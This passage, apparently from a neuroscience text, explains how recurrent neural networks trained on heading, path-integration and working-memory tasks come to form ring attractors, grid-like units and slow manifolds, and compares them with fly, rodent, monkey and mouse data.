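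Theorists had proposed much the same circuit for rodents in the 1990s, as Dorrell and Whittington (2026) recount in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* The fly gives researchers a known circuit to compare with a trained network.

### A network of 100 units

Cueva, Wang, Chin and Wei made that comparison in 2020, in *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*. Their RNN had 100 units with a time constant of 250 ms. Every unit could connect to every other unit but not to itself, and the starting weights were random. The network first received the sine and cosine of its starting heading, then only its angular velocity, one number per step.

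A trial lasted 500 steps of 25 ms, or 12.5 seconds. The simulated animal turned at an average of about 100 degrees per second, so the network had to add up about 1,250 degrees of clockwise and counterclockwise turning. Two readouts had to match the sine and cosine of the current heading. The training error also penalized high firing rates, and every unit received random noise at every step.

After training, 12 units were silent. The other 88 were either compass units, tuned to heading but hardly at all to turning speed, or shifters, tuned to both. Some shifters fired most during clockwise turns and the rest during counterclockwise turns. In each of these groups, the preferred headings covered the circle roughly evenly. Before training, the network had shown no pronounced tuning of this kind.

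Sorting the units by group and then by preferred heading showed how they were connected. Compass units excited other compass units with similar preferred headings and inhibited those with opposite ones. Clockwise shifters excited compass units whose preferred headings lay clockwise of their own and inhibited those whose headings lay counterclockwise, while counterclockwise shifters did the reverse.

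The shifted cosine of the ring model has the same form. Let $\Delta$ be the angle from the sending unit's preferred heading to the receiving unit's, counted counterclockwise. Two rings with opposite shifts then have the weights

$$J_0 + J_1\cos(\Delta \mp \psi) = J_0 + J_1\cos\psi\cos\Delta \;\pm\; J_1\sin\psi\sin\Delta ,$$

with the upper signs for the counterclockwise ring. The cosine term holds the bump. The sine term pushes it, by exciting units on one side and inhibiting units equally far away on the other.

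The match with the fly is looser. A fly's shifter neurons connect to compass neurons one to one, whereas each trained shifter unit excited many compass units. No one had observed the inhibition behind the bump in a fly, so Cueva and colleagues presented it as a prediction.

They also ran the trained network from the same starting state for 180 sequences, without any turning. They plotted the activity along its first two principal components, the two directions in state space along which it varied most, which accounted for 91% of the variance. The trajectories spread out from the centre like spokes and settled around a circle, at positions that matched the headings. In an ideal ring whose bump of activity covers half the units, two components would account for 84% of the variance in firing rates, and a wider bump would raise that figure. The comparison is rough because the 91% includes the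 paths out from the centre, but the network's activity is about as close to two-dimensional as that of a hand-built ring.

### Cutting the connections

To find out what each group did, the experimenters set its outgoing weights to zero while the network was running.

With no turning, the intact network holds a bump in all three groups. Cutting the output of the compass units replaced every bump with diffuse activity, and the readout lost the heading. After the connections were restored, a bump formed again without any outside cue, which would not have happened if the bump simply followed the network's inputs. A ring under steady drive should recover this way, because any small unevenness in its activity grows into a bump.

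Cutting the output of the clockwise shifters made all three bumps drift counterclockwise, and cutting that of the counterclockwise shifters made them drift clockwise. Both groups must therefore push the bumps even when the heading is constant, and their pushes normally cancel. Hahnloser, Xie and Seung's pair of rings works the same way. With both groups of shifters cut, the compass units still held a steady bump, so the network does not need the shifters to hold a heading.

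The same theory explains why cutting the clockwise shifters impairs clockwise turns and also speeds up counterclockwise ones. The clockwise shifters normally fire a little during counterclockwise turns and slow them down.

In these experiments, the network meets most of the requirements set out earlier for a ring. We would need to look more closely at its fixed points to tell whether the resting states form an exact continuum.

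### Slow turns and fast turns

The mix of units depended on the movements used in training. Networks trained on slow turns developed more compass units and fewer shifters than networks trained on fast turns. Cueva and colleagues suggest that a stable bump matters more when turning is slow and quick updates matter more when it is fast, and that the heading circuits of different species may vary for the same reason.

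The ring model's speed limit is $\tan\psi/\tau$. With $\tau = 250$ ms, turning at 100 degrees per second requires a shift of at least 24 degrees, and turning at 200 degrees per second requires at least 41 degrees. Compass units contribute feedback with no shift, which weakens the push from the shifters. A network that must follow faster turns therefore needs either larger shifts or a greater share of shifters.

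### Grid cells and the choice of target

Researchers chose the heading network's training target. A dispute over networks that track position in two dimensions, usually from the velocity of a simulated rat, showed how much a target can determine about a trained network. Path integration means adding up movements to keep track of position, and the heading task is its one-dimensional version.

Grid cells, in the medial entorhinal cortex, are the brain cells most closely linked to path integration. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in position, just as the bumps of a ring's units differ only in angle. Place cells, in the hippocampus, usually fire in one or a few places.

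In 2018 two groups, Cueva and Wei and Banino and colleagues, reported grid-like units in networks trained to path-integrate. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, then offered a mathematical reason. Suppose the network must produce a set of target responses $P_i(x)$, one for each simulated place cell $i$, at every position $x$. Under simplifying assumptions, a hidden unit's map of activity over positions, $r(x)$, changes during learning roughly as

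$$\dot r = -\lambda r + \Sigma r, \qquad \Sigma(x,x') = \sum_i P_i(x)\,P_i(x') ,$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant. The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how similar the targets are at two positions. It plays the part that recurrent weights play in a hand-built grid model, and whichever spatial pattern it amplifies most comes to dominate.

So the shape of the targets matters a great deal. The targets that worked had a centre and a surround, each responding positively near one place and negatively in a band around it. If a target is a narrow Gaussian of height $\alpha_E$ and width $\sigma_E$ minus a broad one of height $\alpha_I$ and width $\sigma_I$, a pattern of spatial frequency $k$ in two dimensions grows in proportion to the square of

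$$\hat P(k) = \alpha_E\sigma_E^2\, e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - \alpha_I\sigma_I^2\, e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2} .$$

With Gaussian widths of 12 and 24 cm, if the narrow Gaussian is four times as high as the broad one, $\hat P$ is zero at $k = 0$ and peaks at $k = 0.08$ per cm, which favours a pattern that repeats every 78 cm. If the two heights are equal, power is greatest at zero frequency, where it is about 100 times as high as at the only other peak, and no lattice should form. Power is also greatest at zero frequency without the surround. In the theory, non-negative firing rates also favour hexagonal lattices over square ones.

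Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to see how often grids appear. They varied the architecture, activation function, optimiser and target, but concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids. They counted a network as a path integrator if its position error was below 10 cm in an arena 2.2 m wide, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit had a high grid score, which measures how hexagonal a unit's map is.

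Most networks learned to path-integrate, but few developed grids. Networks trained on coordinates or Gaussian place cells developed none. Grids depended on a particular centre-surround target, the difference of softmaxes. This target scales a narrow and a broad Gaussian so that each sums to one across all the place cells, then subtracts the broad one from the narrow one. Earlier papers had described a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, but their code used softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as described, the networks developed no grids.

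The width of the target also set the grid spacing, and each network formed a single grid module, whereas rodents have several. When the uniform targets were replaced with more realistic place cells, which varied in size and had several firing fields each, the networks' position error stayed as low as before but they no longer formed grids.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in November 2022 with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, arguing that grids had appeared where the theory predicted them and not elsewhere. Their fuller account, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), still presented hexagonal grids as the result of training for path integration with non-negative firing.

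Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that a theory about the spatial frequencies in a target is not a theory of path integration, because even a feedforward network with no velocity input can form grids when it learns to reproduce such targets. They also tested Gaussian targets from 5 to 50 cm wide and found no more grid structure than in filtered noise. Code released in support of the theory had produced square lattices from Gaussian targets, but it used a different architecture, with half the units in one layer randomly switched off during training. Reducing this dropout removed the lattices without harming path integration.

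The evidence supports Schaeffer and colleagues' narrow claim that path integration alone does not produce grids, but path integration does help align them. Dorrell and Whittington point out that when networks only have to encode position, the lattices of different units fall into two orientations 30 degrees apart. Adding path integration aligns the lattices, so the units become shifted copies of one another and the same movement can shift the activity in the same way wherever the animal is. Dorrell and Whittington do not consider the need for special settings a fatal problem, since a brain could use those settings. They are more troubled that real place cells look more like plain Gaussians than like centre-surround targets.

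Adding a constraint can also produce grids. In *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023) rescaled the velocity input so that a small step in any direction moved the network's state by a proportional distance. Hexagonal grids then appeared with Gaussian place cells in several types of RNN. Grid cells still depended on the settings in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026). Place cells formed under nearly all settings, but one change to the model cut the number of grid cells from 58 to 3, and another left none.

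Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy*, instead changed the units, letting each one keep a fraction $1-\alpha$ of its previous firing rate at every step. The average grid score was 0.33 without this leak ($\alpha = 1$) and higher for $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 1. With noisy velocity inputs, the best values of $\alpha$ were between 0.90 and 0.95. On 20-step paths, $\alpha = 0.95$ lowered the position error from 5.50 to 5.05 cm. All these networks were trained on the difference of softmaxes, so the leak sharpened a pattern that the target already favoured. The heading network formed a ring with an equivalent $\alpha$ of 0.1, a value that would have given poor grids in these networks.

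### What a sine and cosine target supplies

Applied to heading, the learning theory gives a striking result. The targets are $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, so

$$\Sigma(\theta,\theta') = \cos\theta\cos\theta' + \sin\theta\sin\theta' = \cos(\theta-\theta') .$$

This cosine also appears in the hand-built ring's weights. As a target, it contains a single spatial frequency, one cycle per turn, whereas a centre-surround target favours a band of frequencies. The single frequency encourages each unit to develop one broad peak and helps explain why two components account for most of the variance.

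The target also requires the activity to trace a circle when projected onto the two readout directions. In principle, the activity itself could follow a helix instead of a closed loop, moving one coil along with every full turn. The readouts would stay correct because a helix viewed from one end looks like a circle. But noise limits how closely the coils can be packed, so a network with bounded firing rates would eventually have no room for another coil.

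In *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2026), Xu, Song and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the structure of the task. Turns can be added in any order, and a full turn restores the original heading. If the neural code preserves this addition, stays bounded and has no edges, it must have the topology of a circle. The argument does not determine how individual cells respond.

The loop is therefore the least surprising part of the result. The cuts confirmed that some units hold the bump while two other groups push it in opposite directions, and that the pushes cancel at rest. These features are better evidence that the network learned a mechanism, because neither the target nor the topology specifies them. A useful control would be to keep the task but replace the sine and cosine target with, for example, a set of narrow bumps or a running total of degrees turned. Cueva and colleagues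 varied the turning speed and the optimiser but not the target.

### Noise, and activity without input

A loop of states is not yet an attractor, because nearby states must also return to it. Noise during training supplies a reason for them to do so. Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk (2026), in *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay*, build on a 2024 proof by Krishna and colleagues about path-integrating RNNs. If the noise is Gaussian and the network does the best it can at each step, its activity $r$ should change by

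$$\Delta r = D^{\dagger}\dot s\,\Delta t + \sigma^2 \Delta t\,\nabla \log p(r) + \sigma\eta .$$

The first term uses the velocity $\dot s$ to update the tracked quantity $s$, and $D^{\dagger}$ converts that update into a change in activity. The middle term pulls the activity towards states that were common during training, where the density $p(r)$ is high. The last term is noise of strength $\sigma$.

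If a heading network has faced every direction equally often, $p(r)$ is constant along the loop and decreases away from it. The pull then corrects deviations from the loop but doesn't move activity along it, as a ring attractor should. If the network had faced some directions more often than others, it would develop preferred headings.

When the velocity input stops, noise and the middle term still move the activity, so the network wanders through states like those it visited during the task. Neuroscientists call this replay when it occurs in a resting or sleeping brain, and they have observed it in the anterior thalamus as well as the hippocampus. Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues trained RNNs on paths through simulated mazes and then removed the input. The replayed paths resembled the training paths and stopped in similar places, such as the ends of the arms in a T-shaped maze.

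Two changes made after training altered the replay. The first subtracted a running average of each unit's recent activity from its output, much as trailing inhibition drives the bump forward in the symmetric HVC model. Replay then escaped from its resting places and visited more of the maze, though in most tasks it took longer to reach the ends. The second added the activity's recent rate of change to each unit's input, which gave the activity momentum and let replayed paths reach their ends in up to 30% less time than the training paths. A trained network can thus run through the same states at different speeds with the same recurrent weights.

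### Rings inside a position tracker

Rings also turn up in networks that track position. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, sorted the units of a trained RNN by their spatial firing maps and pruned the connections between groups to trace the flow of information. Velocity went first to band cells, which fire in parallel stripes across the floor. Band and grid cells then tracked position together, and the grid cells passed it to the output. Dorrell and Whittington interpret this as two ring attractors, each integrating movement in one direction. They add that two earlier studies found such networks can path-integrate without their grid cells.

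A band cell turns position into an angle. If its stripes are a distance $\ell$ apart and $x$ is the position measured perpendicular to them, the phase is $\theta = 2\pi x/\ell$, and walking at speed $v$ in that direction advances the phase at $2\pi v/\ell$. With stripes 50 cm apart, walking at 25 cm per second is equivalent to turning at 180 degrees per second, so the heading mechanism can track this phase unchanged. Two such rings, with stripes at an angle to each other, determine the position within a repeating tile. A hexagonal grid is the sum of three striped patterns 60 degrees apart, but two rings are enough to produce it because the phase of the middle pattern is the sum of the other two phases.

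On this account, the network forms grids on top of the bands because of the centre-surround target. The target may also encourage the bands themselves, since position in a box, unlike heading, does not repeat. But Cueva and Wei found band-like units in 2018 with plain coordinates as the target, so a periodic target cannot be the only cause.

The brain seems to do this differently. Some entorhinal neurons, the grid system's equivalent of shifters, respond to both a grid of places and a direction of movement. Their estimated connections to ordinary grid cells are offset in the way that would move a two-dimensional bump. Dorrell and Whittington know of no trained network that path-integrates with such cells, whereas the heading network developed shifters that were not built into its design.

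## Is the learned ring a true attractor?

The heading network of Cueva and colleagues passes most tests for a ring, but we can't tell from its behaviour during a trial whether every angle is an exact fixed point, because a bump of activity that drifts by 0.1 degrees per second moves only 1.25 degrees in a 12.5-second trial.

There is good reason to doubt that training could produce an exact continuous attractor, because almost any small change in the weights destroys a continuum of fixed points. Neuroscientists call this the fine-tuning problem. An ordinary fixed point stays stable if its eigenvalue shifts from $-2$ to $-1.99$, but a continuous attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Training keeps changing the weights, and each update is partly random because it depends on a random batch of trials. Synapses in a living brain also fluctuate.

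### Two units that remember a number

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate the problem with a network of only two threshold-linear units:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + [Wx + b]_+, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with time measured in units of the time constant. Each unit receives a constant drive of 1 and inhibits the other with a weight of 1. While both are active, adding and subtracting their two equations gives

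$$\frac{d(x_1+x_2)}{dt} = 2 - 2(x_1+x_2), \qquad \frac{d(x_1-x_2)}{dt} = 0 .$$

The sum of the two units settles quickly at 1 (eigenvalue $-2$), while their difference never changes (eigenvalue $0$). The resting states therefore form a line segment from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, and the network can store any number between $-1$ and $1$ as this difference.

Adding 0.01 to the first bias barely changes the sum, which settles at 1.005 instead of 1, but it makes the difference grow by 0.01 per time unit. Whatever number the network was storing, the first unit ends up at 1.01 and the second silent, so the memory is lost. This takes at most about 200 time units, the time needed to drift from one end of the line to the other, or 20 seconds with a time constant of 100 ms. Over a two-second delay, the stored number shifts by 0.2, a tenth of its range.

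Errors in the weights do similar damage. If the two units inhibit each other with a weight of 1.01, the difference $d = x_1 - x_2$ obeys $dd/dt = 0.01\,d$, so it grows until one unit silences the other. With a weight of 0.99, it shrinks towards zero. Ságodi and colleagues calculate that small random errors in all four weights leave one stable fixed point three times out of four, and two stable fixed points with a saddle between them the rest of the time. Some changes preserve the line, such as adding the same amount to all four weights, but a random error has zero probability of being one of them.

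Ring attractors are also fragile. The team took the small ring of Noorman and colleagues, which has six units and perfectly tuned weights between $-6.4$ and $1.6$, and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights. The continuum collapsed to between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points. The number depended on the pattern of the errors and stayed the same over a range of error sizes. Another standard design, with smooth units and weights that fall off as a Gaussian, has only as many stable angles as it has units, even without added errors.

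### The slow manifold that survives

In the disturbed two-unit network, any error in the sum still shrinks to a quarter of a percent of its original size within three time units, so the state quickly settles onto a line, which has moved by less than 0.004. The only damage is that the state now drifts slowly along that line.

A theorem that Neil Fenichel proved in 1971 makes this general. It applies to a continuous attractor of finite extent that draws in nearby states firmly everywhere along it, so that the pull never fades towards zero. If the network's equation changes by a small enough amount, a curve or surface of the same shape survives close to the old one. It still attracts nearby states, and on a closed shape such as a ring, a state that reaches it stays on it. What it loses is stillness. The state now drifts along the surviving shape, at a speed that shrinks in proportion to the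 change, so the continuous attractor has become a slow manifold. (The theorem assumes smooth equations, and threshold-linear units, whose response has a kink, need some extra conditions.)

Drift on a ring can take only a few forms. If it reverses direction, there is a stable fixed point wherever it converges from both sides and a saddle wherever it diverges. These must alternate, so a ring normally has equal numbers of each. If the drift never reverses, the state moves slowly round the ring for ever in a limit cycle.

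The drift speed also limits how much the network can forget. Ságodi and colleagues prove that

$$\text{average error after time } t \;\le\; t \times \text{greatest drift speed on the manifold}.$$

In the two-unit example, the bound is 0.2 after 20 time units, which is about the actual error. It is useful only for short times, because an error on a ring can never exceed 180 degrees. It also leaves out noise, which adds a random walk to the drift.

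Conversely, if the greatest drift speed is $\eta$, some correction to the equation no larger than $\eta$ stops the drift and restores a continuous attractor. Ságodi and colleagues therefore use the greatest drift speed to measure how far a network is from the ideal. This is a distance between equations, though, and it may be impossible to produce the correction by changing the network's weights.

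### What training finds

The theorem describes networks that are already close to a continuous attractor, but training might have found a quite different way to remember an angle. To find out, Ságodi and colleagues trained networks on the heading task, with trials of 256 steps, and on a memory-guided saccade task, named after the rapid eye movements that animals make in the original experiments. In each 512-step trial of the saccade task, the network received a target angle and, after a delay of 50 to 400 steps, a signal to report it.

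The networks were either plain RNNs with one of three activation functions (threshold-linear, tanh or rectified tanh) or one of two gated designs, long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which learned gates control how much of its old state a unit keeps. The networks had 64, 128 or 256 units, except the LSTMs, which had half as many to keep the number of weights similar. There were ten networks for each combination of type and size. Random noise disturbed the state at every step of training.

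The experimenters then let each trained network run without input for 16 trial lengths and traced the closed curve along which its activity slowed down. Every network that had learned its task well had a slow manifold. Most often this was a ring of alternating stable points and saddles, and none of the rings was an exact continuum. In the example networks whose eigenvalues they examined, the largest eigenvalue stayed around zero along the ring and was clearly separated from the next one.

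A few networks trained on the saccade task learned a slow torus instead. Their activity kept circling one of several small loops arranged around a larger ring. The loop's position on the ring encoded the angle, and the readout stayed close to that angle all the way round the loop. Here too, only the drift between remembered angles has to be slow.

The network of Cueva and colleagues learned almost the same task, also with noise, so its ring is very probably an approximate attractor of the common kind. A ring built without noise can be far more fragile. Ságodi and colleagues made three ten-unit networks by solving for weights that placed fixed points with chosen eigenvalues on a circle. Disturbances of size 0.01 within the plane of the circle died away, but disturbances a thousand times smaller in other directions typically drove the state away permanently.

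A network trained for memory need not develop a slow manifold. In their argument, Ságodi and colleagues assume that each remembered value corresponds to a place in state space, with neighbouring values at neighbouring places. A synfire chain violates this assumption because the set of units active for a given value after one second differs from the set active after two. A network could therefore use a sequence of activity to remember an angle through a delay, without having anything like a ring attractor.

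### Why equal scores in training hide different memories

The number of stable points varied widely among networks that had learned the same task equally well. Training penalises errors only up to the end of a trial, and over that period how fast the network's state drifts matters much more than where it would eventually settle.

The earlier example of a rippled ring, without rotation, shows how far two such networks can part company afterwards. The stored angle obeys

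$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -v \sin n\theta ,$$

where $n$ is again the number of evenly spaced stable points and $v$ is the greatest speed. Take $v = 0.006$ degrees per step and compare a network that has 4 stable points with one that has 24.

| Time since the angle was stored | Average error, 4 stable points | Average error, 24 stable points |
|---|---|---|
| 256 steps (one trial) | 1.0° | 1.0° |
| 2,560 steps | 9.2° | 3.7° |
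| No limit | 22.5° | 3.75° |

At the end of a trial, the two cannot be told apart by their training error, and both lie within the bound of $256 \times 0.006 = 1.5$ degrees. Eventually every angle drifts to its nearest stable point, so the average error approaches $90/n$ degrees. As predicted, the trained networks' error at the end of a trial stayed below the bound set by the drift speed, and their long-run error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. The LSTMs and GRUs followed the same pattern as the plain networks. A ring that had turned into a limit cycle would have the largest long-run error, since it eventually carries some stored angles to the opposite side.

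Testing a network or an animal only at the delays it trained on therefore shows little about what it has learned. Longer delays would reveal the stable points, because the reported angles would begin to cluster around them.

### Storing the angle in a phase difference

A year earlier, in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023), three of the same four researchers had proposed using oscillations instead. Small changes in the weights slightly alter a limit cycle's shape and period but don't destroy it. A push along the cycle moves the network's state ahead in phase, and that lead persists, so it can store a value.

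Reading the lead requires something to compare it with, so the model has a pair of oscillators with the same period $P$. Clockwise turns advance one of them and counterclockwise turns advance the other. The regular ticking cancels when one phase is subtracted from the other, which leaves

$$\Delta\phi = \frac{P}{2\pi}\int \omega\, dt \quad \text{(modulo } P),$$

where $\omega$ is the angular velocity. With a period of 100 ms, a quarter turn changes the lag between the oscillators by 25 ms.

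In the model, the two oscillators turn this lag into a bump by sending spikes around a ring of neurons in opposite directions. The spikes meet at a place that depends on the lag, and the neurons there respond most strongly. The bump only reads out the heading, which is stored in the lag. The model therefore predicts that destroying part of the ring would leave the stored heading intact, whereas a ring attractor would lose it, and that resetting the oscillators' phases would erase the heading at once. Experiments could test both predictions.

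The paper acknowledges that its proposal also has a fine-tuning problem. If the periods differ by 0.1%, the lag changes by 0.1 ms per cycle, and the stored heading rotates by 3.6 degrees per second. The paper suggests that the brain might set the periods through quantities that learning doesn't alter, such as the time a signal takes to travel between the hemispheres. Nerve fibres that share a pathway would then give nearly identical periods. The original LSTM similarly had a built-in memory that no trainable weight could disturb.

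Training experiments only partly support this idea. RNNs that the team initialized as pools of independent oscillators learned some tasks with long delays more reliably than RNNs with standard initial weights, but had often stopped oscillating by the end of training. In the 2024 experiments, too, most networks settled on fixed points. However, those networks had linear readouts, and Ságodi and colleagues note that an oscillator memory may need a nonlinear one, so the experiments may have ruled out this solution from the start.

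### When a new stimulus arrives

All of these analyses study the network while it holds its angle without new input. A brain keeps receiving visual input while it remembers, and any later input can move the stored angle because a ring attractor does not correct shifts along the ring.

In *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits*, a preprint from March 2025, Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues trained RNNs to remember the direction of a cue while ignoring a distractor that appeared during the delay. Networks trained without distractors remembered the cue to within 10 degrees on average, but failed when a distractor appeared. Monkeys doing a similar task erred more when the distractor was 45 degrees from the cue than when it was 135 or 180 degrees away, while these networks did the opposite.

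Adding arrows gives a rough idea of why. If the memory is an arrow of length 1 and the distractor is an arrow half as long, a distractor 45 degrees away from the memory turns the sum by about 15 degrees, and one 135 degrees away turns it by about 29. The experimenters took the network's choice to be whichever of eight evenly spaced directions was nearest to its output, so a shift of more than 22.5 degrees counts as an error. In this example, only the distractor 135 degrees away causes an error.

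Networks trained with distractors learned to resist them while keeping the ring. The recurrent weights between units followed a cosine of the difference in the units' preferred directions at the end of the delay, as in the hand-built model. But most units had preferred a different direction while the cue was on. Each unit in effect had one preference from its input connections and another from its recurrent connections.

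This mismatch scatters the distractor's effect. In one example network, the cosine component of the input weights had an amplitude of 0.02 with the units sorted by their preferences during the cue, but only 0.001 with them sorted by their preferences at the end of the delay, compared with 0.044 for the recurrent weights. Across 20 networks, the tuning changes cut the input's effective strength to about 6% on average. The cue still works because no bump exists when it arrives, so a weak net input is enough to determine where one forms. The distractor has to move a bump that the recurrent weights already support.

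Zahorodnii and colleagues then built networks by hand to check that single mechanisms could do the job. Four of them worked about as well as training:

- A gate passes the cue to the ring, and the ring's activity then closes the gate.
- The recurrent weights are more than four times as strong as the input weights.
- Each unit's input preference differs from its ring preference by a random angle.
- Slightly more than half the units have matching preferences, and in the rest the two are exactly opposite. A split of 55% to 45% would cancel nine tenths of the input.

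In recordings from the monkey medial superior temporal area, which processes visual motion, some neurons kept their preferred direction between cue and delay, others reversed it, and few fell in between. In the trained networks, preferred directions shifted by all amounts, so their solution differed from the monkeys'. A hand-built model combining gating and reversal matched the neural activity most closely. Unlike reversal alone, it also reproduced the monkeys' greater difficulty with nearby distractors.

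The recordings also contain a sign of a ring. If a bump wanders a little from trial to trial, two neurons whose preferred directions lie on either side of the cue should vary in opposite ways, because the bump moves towards one and away from the other, while neurons on the same side should vary together. The correlations in the monkeys changed with the cue direction as predicted, although shared input appeared to raise all of them.

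These changes of preference can mislead someone looking for a ring in a trained network. The ring appears clearly when the units are ordered by their preferences late in the delay, but ordering them by their responses to the cue would blur it.

### Dividing instead of subtracting

If training usually leaves a ring with isolated stable points, perhaps a different kind of unit would bring it closer to a continuum. In August 2026, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, tried an operation that is common in the cerebral cortex. In divisive normalisation, the pooled activity of many neurons divides each neuron's input, where ordinary inhibition would subtract from it. Their network has excitatory units $R_i$ and inhibitory units $G_i$:

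$$\tau_R \frac{dR_i}{dt} = -R_i + \frac{\sum_j J_{ij} f(R_j) + I_i}{\eta_i + G_i}, \qquad \tau_G \frac{dG_i}{dt} = -G_i + \sum_j K_{ij} f(R_j) .$$

The weights $J$ and $K$ are all positive, $I_i$ is the outside input and $\eta_i$ is a positive constant that prevents division by zero. When activity rises, $G$ also rises and scales down the excitation, which restrains runaway growth while largely preserving the relative pattern across units.

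They trained this network, GRUs and LSTMs on the same two kinds of task that Ságodi and colleagues had used. On the saccade task, the divisive network's slow manifold consisted almost entirely of marginal fixed points, where the drift was too weak to classify as stable or unstable. This is about as close to a continuous attractor as a numerical test can show. On the heading task, the network had relatively few stable points, more saddles, some marginal points and occasional limit cycles. Since stable points and saddles must alternate on a ring, the surplus of saddles probably reflects how the analysis classifies nearly stationary points. The result still suggests a flatter ring than those of the GRUs and LSTMs, which mostly had alternating stable points and saddles.

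The comparison with gated networks is hard to interpret. About 90% of the divisive networks formed a proper ring. Fewer than half of the GRUs and LSTMs did, and neither type learned the saccade task at all. Gu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards discrete attractors in gated designs. But gated networks trained by Ságodi and colleagues did form slow rings. The divisive network also started training with each unit moving only about a tenth of the way to its new value at each step, which helps because it makes the network a slow integrator before it has learned anything.

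Replacing the division with subtraction is a better test, and it produced a more limited result. Both versions performed well on both tasks. On the saccade task, which has no input during the delay, subtraction also gave a ring of marginal points. The subtractive ring broke up into many stable points only on the heading task, where input keeps arriving. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the units' thresholds. In their explanation, changing input keeps switching units on and off, which abruptly changes which connections are active, whereas the same units stay active during a delay without input.

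Over very long delays, a ring with separate stable points can store an angle more accurately than a flatter ring. Gu and colleagues found that noise made the angle drift without limit in the divisive network, while the stable points of the subtractive network limited the error. Suppose noise alone spreads a stored angle by $\sqrt{t}$ degrees after $t$ seconds. On a perfectly flat ring, the typical error reaches 10 degrees after 100 seconds. On a ring with 24 evenly spaced stable points, the angle settles at the nearest one, which gives a typical error of about 4.3 degrees. This ring is more accurate from about 19 seconds onwards, provided that noise rarely moves the state from one stable point to the next.

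## Mouse parietal cortex: sequences from a mostly random network

A network can also remember a value without a ring attractor, by running a different neural sequence for each value. Recordings from mice that had to remember which way to turn in a maze suggest that the brain sometimes does this. Two of the experimenters later helped build an RNN that reproduced the recordings after training changed only a small share of its weights.

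### Remembering which way to turn

In *Choice-specific sequences in parietal cortex during a virtual-navigation decision task*, Harvey, Coen and Tank (2012) had mice run through a virtual T-shaped maze on a spherical treadmill, with their heads held in place. Patterns on the walls of the first stretch showed whether the water reward was on the left or right. The next stretch, the delay, looked the same on every trial, so the mouse had to remember the cue until it reached the junction. On average, the cue lasted 5.1 seconds, the delay 4.2 seconds and the turn 3 seconds. The mice chose correctly on 83% of trials.

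The task depends on the posterior parietal cortex (PPC), which in the mouse lies between the visual and somatosensory areas. When the experimenters silenced it with the drug muscimol, accuracy fell from 85%, the level with saline, to 54%, which is close to chance. The drug made no significant difference in a version of the maze with a visible cue at the reward site, so the mice could still see and steer.

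Harvey and colleagues imaged about 65 PPC neurons at a time, using a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron fires. Of the most active neurons, 73% responded at a particular time in the trial. Of those, 71% responded differently on left and right trials, and the remaining 29% were active on both. A typical neuron was active for only about 11% of a trial. Sorted by when they were active, the neurons formed a sequence that covered the whole trial, with one set of neurons for left turns and another for right turns. Shuffled data produced no such sequences. This control is important because sorting can make even random activity look ordered.

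Neurons with different preferred turns and different active times lay side by side in the cortex. We can infer little about their connections from their positions alone, since the head direction cells of rodents aren't physically arranged in a ring, even though ring attractor models connect them in one.

### Training part of a random network

Rajan, Harvey and Tank (2016), in *Recurrent Network Models of Sequence Generation and Memory*, wanted to know how much wiring a network needs to produce such a sequence. They called their method partial in-network training. It works as follows:

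1. The network has 437 units, one for each recorded neuron that they wanted to reproduce. The weights start out random, with excitation and inhibition balanced on average, and are strong enough to make the activity chaotic. Each unit has a time constant of 10 ms and receives its own irregular input, which repeats exactly on every trial and stands in for the changing view of the maze.
2. The experimenters convert each neuron's fluorescence into a firing rate and calculate the input that a unit would need in order to fire at that rate. This is the unit's target.
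3. They pick a fraction $p$ of the units at random. Only the outgoing weights of these units can change. With $p$ = 12%, there are about 52 of them, so each unit in the network has 52 adjustable incoming weights and 385 fixed ones.
4. At every 1 ms step, they compare each unit's recurrent input with its target and adjust the weights to reduce the difference.
5. After 500 passes through the 10.5-second trial, they switch learning off and let the network run.

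Step 4 uses a version of recursive least squares. Let $r_j$ be the firing rate of unit $j$, $z_i = \sum_j W_{ij} r_j$ the recurrent input to unit $i$, and $T_i$ its target. With $j$, $k$ and $l$ running over the chosen units only, the change in a weight is

$$\Delta W_{ij} = -\,\frac{(z_i - T_i)\sum_k P_{jk} r_k}{1 + \sum_{k,l} r_k P_{kl} r_l} .$$

The matrix $P$ is a running estimate of the inverse correlation matrix of the chosen units' rates. Each update divides the current error by $1 + \sum r_k P_{kl} r_l$, as substituting the new weights into $z_i$ shows. If $P$ starts as the identity matrix and the 52 chosen units fire at half their maximum rate, the first update divides the error by 14. As learning continues, $P$ shrinks for activity patterns that have occurred often, so later corrections disturb them less.

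This problem is easier than the one backpropagation through time solves. Every unit has its own target at every moment, so the training algorithm doesn't have to compute how a weight will affect errors many time steps later.

### Two measures of success

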